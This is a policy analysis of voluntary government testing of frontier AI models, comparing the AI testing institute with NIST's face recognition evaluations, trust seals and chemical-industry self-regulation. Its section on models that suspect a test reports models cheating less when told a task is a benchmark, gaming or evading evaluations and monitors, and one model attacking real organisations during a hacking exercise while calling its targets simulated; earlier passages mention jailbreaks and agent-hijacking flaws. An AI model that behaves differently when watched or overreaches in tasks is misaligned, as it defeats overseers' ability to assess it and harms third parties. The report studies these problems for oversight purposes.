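### Findings that changed a product

The best evidence that the tests have made products safer comes from the developers. CyberScoop reported that in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with the American and British institutes, whose researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the companies' models. OpenAI said the American institute had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. The company fixed them within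 one business day. Anthropic said a jailbreak developed by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the same pattern, in which testers find weaknesses and work with the company to repair them. Companies have good reason to cooperate with this kind of testing, because a hijacked agent harms their own customers, the repair is usually cheap, and they can announce the flaw after fixing it. It is less clear that a company would accept a finding that required it to hold back a profitable model for months.

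According to Transformer, the more recent documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American institute found. The American institute may have reported findings that the companies could not publish, particularly from classified tests. But the British institute also has far more money and staff, which probably explains part of the difference.

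The institute's findings have not stopped a release in any publicly known case. Its best opportunity to stop one came in the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, took part in technical meetings with the company, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence. The president's senior advisers argued over the decision, and the treasury secretary and White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

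This result is awkward for both sides of the debate over writing the institute into law. The government blocked a model even though no law required testing, but the people who had tested the model had little say in the decision.

### Leadership and the White House in late 2026

In April, the administration fired the institute's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. This sets a bad precedent for an institute that needs to recruit from the companies it tests. The resignation of his successor, Fall, left the institute without a permanent head in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and it still lacked one in November. As of July, the institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research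 on language models at OpenAI.

The June executive order gave much of the new testing work to other agencies. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to run the classified benchmark for hacking ability. The Brennan Center doubts that CISA has the capacity, because the administration has removed a third of its workforce and pushed out almost every senior career official. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

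The institute "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The details are hard to establish because the White House announced in August that the framework was final but disclosed neither the metrics nor a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

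In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute, Reuters reported, citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Their departure would be a large loss for an office that can afford perhaps 20 staff, unless the three continued to run it from the White House. By November, former officials described an informal reporting arrangement, and it was unclear whether the three had formally moved.

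President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The administration has not publicly defined a role for the institute in the task force. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, so the task force would still need someone to test models beforehand.

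The institute has continued to write guidance for other testers, including recent advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. On November 24 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which describes draft practices for measuring uplift and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

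## NIST's earlier voluntary tests of vendors' products

NIST has tested companies' face recognition software for more than two decades and publishes every score under the company's name, whereas the institute keeps most of its findings on American models private. No law requires vendors to take part, but by 2022 NIST had received 814 algorithms from 296 developers for its main test, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. The program is good evidence that voluntary government testing can work, although frontier AI lacks several of the conditions behind the program's success.

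### From sealed software to a public score

NIST ran the program as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) from 1999 until July 2023, when it split the program in two. One, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), tests whether software can identify a person. The other covers other uses of face images, such as estimating someone's age.

To enter, a developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to an interface that NIST publishes, so every algorithm takes in photos and returns results in the same format. The developer then checks the software with a validation package, encrypts it and sends NIST a download link. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which covers the video test.

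NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photos the developers never see, so they can't train on the test. Developers submit compiled software, which lets them keep their source code secret from NIST. *IREX 10* reports that NIST's iris recognition test also uses data that never leaves the agency.

Under the 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST is to publish all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any record of it only until NIST receives the software, so it cannot hide a bad score by withdrawing.

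NIST used to hold the tests every two to four years. Companies wanted them more often, and in 2017 NIST began accepting algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Developers may now enter each main test once every four months, under the rules in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025).

### Two kinds of error

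In the one-to-one test, the software compares two photos and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the photos as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software wrongly matches. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match.

Suppose NIST gave an algorithm 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person and a million pairs of different people. The results might look like this:

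| Threshold | Same-person pairs it fails to match | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs it matches | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| High | 200 | 2% | 10 | 0.001% |

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. A vendor could lower either error rate by letting the other rise, so NIST fixes the false match rate and ranks algorithms by their false non-match rates. In early 2026, an Iris ID algorithm placed 112th on border photos with a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At those rates, it would wrongly reject about 11 in 1,000 genuine travelers and accept about one in a million impostors.

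In the one-to-many test, the software searches for one face in a large collection, as police do with mugshots. Small error rates add up in such a search. If software with a false match rate of one in a million compares a stranger's face with a million photos, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 percent. Some algorithms search in other ways, so NIST has to test searching separately.

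### Thirty years of falling error rates

The only face recognition algorithm in the Defense Department's 1993 test failed to match 79 percent of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, according to Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*. The failure rate was 54 percent by 1997 and averaged 20 percent in NIST's 2002 test. In NIST's one-to-many test, searches failed to return the right person 5 percent of the time in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018.

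Publishing the scores probably helped. A developer that sees a rival do much better learns that better performance is possible, according to an article on NIST's image tests by AFCEA, a defense technology association. But the main technical advance, which all the top algorithms used in 2018, was convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method that researchers had developed largely outside NIST's program. NIST's tests showed buyers how much better the new software was.

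### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of whether face recognition errors affected some groups more than others. The researchers tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot records listed race. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

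Most of the algorithms were less accurate for some groups than for others. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

In good-quality immigration photos, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters, although the researchers did not study causes.

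False non-matches followed a different pattern. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, while Asian people and American Indians had the highest. In the border photos, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Better photos reduce false non-matches, but false match rates differed between groups even when the photos were good. In a police search, a false match can lead officers to accuse an innocent person.

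Some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasized this and questioned claims that the technology is inherently biased. The trade group was right that large differences are avoidable, but they can still affect people whose local police bought a different algorithm.

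Since 2017, NIST had given developers data on demographic differences, hoping they would fix those differences. But Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers entered its tests mainly to reduce false non-matches overall, so the researchers planned to report results in a way that would push developers toward equal false match rates.

In 2022, NIST published summary measures that compared the worst group's error rates with the average across groups. The worst group's false match rate was about six to more than 300 times the average, depending on the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The ratio for false non-matches was almost always between one and two.

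### The program in 2025 and 2026

NIST still runs the tests, though it paused them from early August to September 8, 2025, while it updated its computers (Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*). In early 2026, the one-to-one ranking listed more than 350 algorithms, fewer than the 814 NIST had received by 2022, probably because the ranking leaves out many older versions. The most accurate came from companies such as Cloudwalk in China, Innovatrics in Slovakia and Paravision in the United States.

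NIST now reports demographic differences in each algorithm's error rates. *FRTE Demographics*, with tables dated March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. It then lists the best and worst rates among 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. By December 2025, NIST was also publishing tables showing how errors in the search test vary by sex and region of birth.

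These tables let a careful buyer avoid the worst algorithms, but they have not eliminated demographic disparities. In September 2026, nearly seven years after the 2019 study, the leading companies changed but the disparities persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

The accuracy rankings have become less informative because so many algorithms do well. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors in the search test were narrowing in August 2026. The American vendor ROC had told a NIST conference in 2025 that it was unclear what errors remained in benchmarks that were "getting saturated". Errors that every leading algorithm makes on the same photo may be due to a flaw in the photo, such as blur.

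In October 2026 NIST set a new minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test for developers entering the search test for the first time (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). It had a similar requirement in 2019. The requirement presumably saves computing time on weak entries.

NIST also can't run every test that buyers need. Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reports that the agency would like to evaluate matching with selfies and scans of driver's licenses but lacks suitable data. For the same reason, NIST paused its tests of whether software can detect a person wearing a mask or holding up a photo to fool the camera.

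### Why vendors entered

Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts and says some contracts require one. No law requires vendors to enter the tests, but those bidding for such contracts have little choice. Few buyers could run a comparable test themselves, because they do not have millions of photos of people whose identities they know.

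An executive at Tech5, which sells biometric systems, similarly said in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* that customers use the results of NIST's fingerprint test when they choose large systems for passports, elections and national identity cards.

The rankings also give vendors free advertising. NIST lets participants publicize their results if they state that NIST does not endorse any product. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the search test. Even a modest result can bring good publicity. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reported that an Entrust algorithm had risen from 289th to 178th place in one category.

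Newcomers have the most to gain from these tests. One of them, TrueSight Laboratories, reached the search leaderboard in September. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) called it a "mystery American developer". A small company could hardly buy such credibility. TrueSight had to adapt its software to the test interface, but NIST supplied the photos, computers and staff.

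Rivals also pressured vendors that did not take part. In 2020 the head of Rank One, now ROC, wrote that several prominent vendors had not submitted an algorithm to the one-to-one test for at least three years and that buyers should avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. The public ranking made this advice easy to give, though it was self-interested.

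### Amazon's absence and other gaps

Market pressure did not persuade every vendor to take part. Amazon did not enter the 2019 study, although it had sold its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police. Amazon said Rekognition ran in the cloud and did not suit NIST's test, which needs software that runs on NIST's own machines. But Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud and had submitted algorithms, so Amazon could probably have done the same.

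As a result, nobody could compare Rekognition with the 189 algorithms on the same photos. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, and NIST's tests had no direct part in that decision.

A good score also may not reflect the product a customer buys. NIST's agreement requires vendors to submit a stable working version of their software, but that version need not be on sale, and Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms in the 2019 study as prototypes. A vendor could submit a slow, very accurate version and sell a faster, less accurate one. NIST publishes speed measurements, which make such a substitution easier to spot, but it does not check what a police department later installs.

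The customer's photos may also be worse than the ones NIST used. NIST (2020) cautions that the low error rates in its search test came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The 2019 study did not use surveillance video or images from the internet. It advised owners to test their own systems on their own photos. This is good advice, but a small police department may not be able to follow it.

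Vendors can also advertise the most flattering part of a result. In 2022 Corsight AI announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white people. In NIST's table, the algorithm's highest false match rate for any group was about 21 times its average across groups. Both could be true, because NIST compared more groups.

### Speech, text retrieval and private laboratories

NIST's tests of speech and text software helped research more than sales. The agency began testing speech recognition in the 1980s, mainly for teams with Defense Department funding. Each team's software transcribed the same recordings, and NIST counted the wrong, missing and extra words. If software makes eight errors in a 100-word passage, its word error rate is 8 percent. This measure let researchers and the officials who funded them see which methods worked.

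In 1992 NIST and the Defense Department's research agency started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) to compare search methods. Teams run the same queries on the same documents, and human assessors judge which results are relevant. TREC bars participants from using their results in advertising, so researchers joined mainly for the shared data and the chance to compare methods. A 2010 study for NIST by the research institute RTI International estimated that each dollar spent on TREC produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

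NIST also runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which checks whether private laboratories are competent to test products. One of them, iBeta in Colorado, tests biometric systems and is accredited under the general international standard for testing laboratories, according to its *Biometrics Capability Statement*. Biometric Update reported that another, BixeLab, can test for demographic differences under a new international standard. The program also accredits laboratories that test encryption products and voting systems.

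Accreditation does not depend on annual appropriations, so it continues during government shutdowns. A similar program for AI could add many testers without much enlarging the institute. But NIST can accredit a laboratory only if it has a recognized method to follow, and NIST's practices for measuring uplift are still a draft. The laboratories would also depend on fees from the companies whose models they tested.

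### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Face recognition software does one job, and NIST can test nearly all of it. A general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, and its abilities may change when someone retrains it or gives it new tools. NIST also has millions of photos, so it can measure very rare errors in face recognition. An algorithm that makes no false matches in three million comparisons very probably has a false match rate below one in a million. If a general-purpose model gives no dangerous answers to 600 questions, testers can conclude only that it would probably give dangerous answers to fewer than 0.5 percent of similar questions, which could still mean many dangerous answers a day from a popular product.

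NIST also knows the right answers in a face recognition test, apart from occasional errors, because the government's records identify the person in each photo. But experts can disagree about whether a model's advice would help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody can safely run the full experiment.

TREC is a closer precedent here because its assessors often disagree about whether a document is relevant. Ellen Voorhees, a NIST researcher, found that using different assessors changed the systems' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Experts might likewise agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree about how dangerous each one is. Their ranking would help a buyer choose between the models, but an official deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how dangerous the model is.

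Measuring a risk precisely does not determine how much of it is acceptable. NIST could measure demographic differences very well, but Grother and colleagues noted that tolerable differences had "never been formally specified in any biometric application".

Vendors entered the face recognition tests largely because NIST published the results by name, which would be harder to do for frontier AI. NIST can safely publish a false match rate, but not some findings about weapons. Developers would also gain less from the scores, because a face recognition vendor wants its software to look capable, while a developer benefits if its model looks weak in a test for dangerous abilities. The institute's public comparisons of Chinese and American models are the closest equivalent to NIST's face recognition rankings, but the Chinese developers did not ask for them.

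Amazon's objection to the face test would apply to most leading American models, because their developers sell access through the cloud and keep the weights secret. The institute therefore tests many models on the developers' own computers, which makes it more dependent on the developers than NIST is in the face tests, where it holds a copy of the software.

The number of companies also affects how much pressure a voluntary program can apply. NIST's 2019 study included 99 developers, so a vendor that stayed away gave its rivals something to advertise and barely affected the program. NIST therefore had little reason to worry about offending a low-ranked vendor. The institute has agreements with five American developers. People would notice if one were absent, but a customer who needs the most capable model is unlikely to reject it for lack of a government score. If one of the five withdrew,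 the institute would lose early access to a large share of frontier models, so it has a strong reason to avoid offending any of them.

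## What voluntary testing can and cannot assure

A developer that joins a voluntary testing program still decides much of what the testers see. If developers with something to hide choose differently from the rest, the models the government tests will differ from those it doesn't, however good the tests are. This selection effect limits the assurance, or justified confidence in a system's properties, that a voluntary program can give about frontier models as a group.

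### How a flawed model can miss the test

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. The developer has several ways to keep the problem from the institute or the public:

1. It can stay out of the program, as Amazon stayed out of NIST's face recognition tests.
2. It can submit a different model and keep this one for its own engineers.
3. It can submit an early version and then train the model further.
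4. It can submit the model two days before launch, when testers have time for little more than a few standard questions.
5. It can provide only the ordinary product, whose refusals may hide what the model knows.
6. It can cooperate fully and then object to publication of the result.

A company can take any of these steps without lying, and most can have an innocent reason. For example, a company may finish training two days before launch because it is in a hurry. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the reason is innocent.

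A developer's say over publication also limits what readers can conclude from the reports they do see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but the public might never hear of a review that a company vetoed.

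### A hundred invented models

Suppose developers have 100 new models, 20 of which have a serious flaw. They have a rough idea which are flawed, so they submit 90 percent of the sound models and only 30 percent of the flawed ones. The test catches 70 percent of the flaws in the submitted models.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 72 | 6 | 78 | 7.7% |
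| Not submitted | 8 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| All models | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |

On average the test catches 4.2 of the six flawed models it covers, which is 21 percent of the 20 flawed models.

Users can be fairly confident in a model that passed, because only about 2.4 percent of those models have a flaw. But most of that confidence comes from knowing that the developer was willing to submit the model, which alone lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 7.7 percent. The test then lowers it to 2.4 percent.

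The public as a whole gets much less protection. Even if developers repair or withdraw every model that fails, which a voluntary program cannot require, 15.8 of the 20 flawed models remain, including 14 that the testers never saw.

The inputs are invented, so it is more useful to see what happens when they change, one at a time.

| Change | Tested models with a flaw | Untested models with a flaw | Share of all flaws found |
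|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 64% | 21% |
| The test catches every flaw | 7.7% | 64% | 30% |
| Developers submit 60% of flawed models | 14% | 50% | 42% |
| Developers submit 90% of flawed models | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| Developers submit only 50% of sound models | 13% | 26% | 21% |
| 40 of the 100 models have a flaw | 18% | 82% | 21% |
| Developers submit every model | 20% | No untested models | 70% |

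The share of flaws found is the submission rate for flawed models multiplied by the test's catch rate. Doubling either rate would double that share, but in this example the submission rate has far more room to rise. A perfect test would find only 30 percent of the flaws if developers kept submitting as before, while the existing test would find 70 percent if they submitted every flawed model. The submission rate for sound models does not affect the number of flaws found.

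A testing program's results can also look worse as the program improves, so an official who wanted clean results would prefer a weaker program. If developers submit 90 percent of their flawed models instead of 30 percent, testers find three times as many flaws, but the share of tested models with a flaw rises from 7.7 to 20 percent.

The example leaves out false alarms, which could change who takes part. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound models, it would flag 3.6 of them along with the 4.2 flawed ones. Almost half of the developers with a bad result would have a sound model, and some of them might not volunteer again.

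Nobody outside the companies knows what share of flawed models developers submit for testing. To estimate that share, the institute would need to know which models developers have not submitted.

### The argument that silence gives a flaw away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect almost everyone to disclose. Suppose models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody discloses, buyers assume every model scores 50, the average. Developers that score above 50 are then underrated, so they publish their scores.

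Buyers now assume that the developers who haven't published have an average score of 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This repeats until only the developers with the worst scores have nothing to gain by publishing. Because buyers take silence as a sign of a low score, nearly all developers publish without a law requiring it.

For this to work, buyers must be able to see which sellers published no result and know that those sellers had one to publish. They must also trust the results that sellers do publish, care about what the test measures and draw the right conclusion when a seller withholds a result. NIST's face recognition tests come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the agency publishes every score with the vendor's name and vendors have pointed out their rivals' absence.

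Secrecy removes the most important of these conditions, because customers usually do not know whether the institute has tested a particular American model. They therefore cannot tell a developer with a terrible result from one with an excellent result or no result. A developer with an excellent result may be unable to prove it, particularly if the test was classified. The White House's pause on public reports also gave every developer an innocent reason for not publishing results.

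Even with full information, many customers would probably still buy the most capable model, because misuse of it mostly harms other people.

The argument applies better to the government, because the institute can notice when a developer releases a major model without submitting it for testing, and officials can consider that when they decide which AI to buy.

The institute could let the public apply some of this pressure by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the developers that refused to let it release results. The list would disclose nothing about weapons, and refusing would have consequences for the developer. Neither bill to write the institute into law would require such a list.

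### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

Website trust seals show what can happen when buyers draw the wrong conclusion. In the 2000s many commercial sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organization that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compared certified sites with about half a million others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware.

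| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of certified sites | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have a TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who trusted a site because of its seal was making a mistake. The result held when he controlled for popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail in more ways.

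TRUSTe (2006) had disputed an earlier version of the finding, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site sent or ban spyware from its downloads, so a site could follow the rules and still treat visitors badly.

An AI developer could benefit from the same confusion. It might truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model, and customers might take that as a sign that the model was safe in general, even if the test covered only hacking.

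In the invented example, developers keep flawed models away from the test. TRUSTe instead attracted sites that needed a better reputation, because its seal was easy to get. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly and had three bad sites where about seven would be typical, though that difference is too small to be sure of. Its process was slow, few sites joined, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. A tester that depends on volunteers has to be strict enough for a pass to be informative without driving most of them away.

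Edelman also found that TRUSTe-certified sites became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He judged the earlier members by their later behavior, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that consumers learn slowly, which lets bad sites benefit from the early members' reputation. Slow learning would be a problem for the theory that buyers infer a flaw from a seller's silence, since that theory requires buyers to interpret signals correctly.

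### Chemical companies without an inspector

The American chemical industry started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

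King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Using the companies' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, they weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members of the industry's self-regulation program polluted more than comparable nonmembers, and their emissions relative to their branch improved more slowly after the program began.

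The slower improvement is less certain. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared companies that joined or left with their own earlier records. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The data better support King and Lenox's conclusion that there was no evidence the program made its members improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that nonmembers had also made.

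King and Lenox argue that a program like Responsible Care can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Self-selection into the program explains only part of their result, because the trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, and many had joined the association for other reasons.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the program's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join, partly by using companies' membership in the trade association before the program existed. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. The finding applies to the program before 2002, when it did not require outside certification.

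King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety body was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The safety body twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

The AI institute should do better than TRUSTe or the chemical association because it runs its own tests and does not rely on fees from the companies it tests. But it needs those companies to give it access, and no regulator backs it as one did in the nuclear industry. The House bill's ban on regulatory use would make it harder for the institute to pass on what a company had told it.

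### What participating developers can still hold back

The five developers with agreements build most of the leading American models, so whether a developer joins matters less now than it did in those industries. However, Meta was not among the five in May 2026. The larger uncertainty is what the participants submit.

Suppose that in a year, five developers each make two major releases, publish six smaller updates and keep two models for internal use, for a total of 50 systems. If they submit only their major releases, every developer takes part but the institute tests only 20 percent of the systems.

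A test tied to public release would miss models that a company keeps for itself. These models are especially important because the company's staff may give them access to valuable code, computers and research. Keeping a model internal removes some dangers, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use.

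The institute has tested some unreleased models, but NIST did not disclose how many, or which ones the institute had not seen.

If a test ends after launch, the developer can still fix problems it finds, but people are already using the model. Later changes can also make a good test out of date. A developer might submit a chatbot in March and in June give it a web browser, a longer memory and permission to run code. Even if the model's weights were identical, officials would learn little from the March test about what the new product could do.

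### Models that suspect a test

Congress could largely stop developers from choosing which models get tested by requiring them to submit every important one, but this would not help the tests catch a larger share of flaws. Tests miss flaws partly because models increasingly identify situations as likely tests, and they may behave differently when they do.

The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*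 (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure does not show how inaccurate the results are. Anthropic came closer to measuring this with tools that read a model's internal states. It found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

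A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

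peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days, covered one task and announced the test openly. But the difference would matter in practice. If a behavior occurs 34 percent of the time, a test of ten independent attempts would reveal it about 98 percent of the time. If the model recognized the test and therefore cut that rate to 7 percent, the same test would reveal it only about half the time.

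Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

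When AISI recreated the incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also found that it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Otherwise, a developer could easily excuse almost any bad result by saying the model thought it was in a simulation.

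Some models also cheat in government tests. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating but treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

All of these problems lower the catch rate, with or without a mandate. If they halved it in the invented example, from 70 to 35 percent, voluntary testing would find 10.5 percent of the flaws and mandatory testing would find 35 percent. A mandate would still be better, but officials would be wrong to treat a pass as proof of safety.

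### The case for cooperation

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that a willing developer gives testers more than a law could easily demand. A statute might entitle the institute to a copy of each model for 30 days, but a company that resented this could comply while answering questions slowly and giving no advice about where the model tends to fail. If the company trusts the testers, it can have an engineer explain a strange result the same afternoon.

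The institute's agreements partly support this argument. Developers often remove safeguards for its tests, and NIST reports that the agreements can be adapted as the technology changes. Congress would find it hard to specify what access testers need, because the most useful kind may change while the bill is pending.

Voluntary cooperation may even extend to models that companies don't release. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. They might check whether the company monitors its AI agents everywhere it uses them and whether the monitors would notice an agent trying to escape control. The evaluator Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI to work toward this. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal risk report for their October review,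 but they expect METR's future reviews of the company to have different terms.

Cooperation can also produce embarrassing publications. Anthropic and Britain's AISI published separate investigations of the July incident on the same day in October, and both were unflattering to the model. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the American institute could publish as freely as AISI.

Suppose deep voluntary access lets testers catch 70 percent of the flaws in the models they see, while grudging compliance with a law would let them catch only 50 percent. Voluntary testing then finds more flaws if developers submit at least 72 percent of their flawed models. At the 30 percent in the invented example, it would find fewer than half as many. The defenders' argument therefore depends on a high submission rate as well as deep access, and the institute has published evidence only about access.

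A law could also set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more. Defenders of voluntary testing could object only by arguing that a legal requirement would itself make companies less open. This is possible, since lawyers tend to be more careful when a regulator may be reading. But the nuclear industry kept a voluntary program that exposed members' faults, even under a regulator with the power to close their plants.

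## Whether voluntary testing leads to mandatory testing

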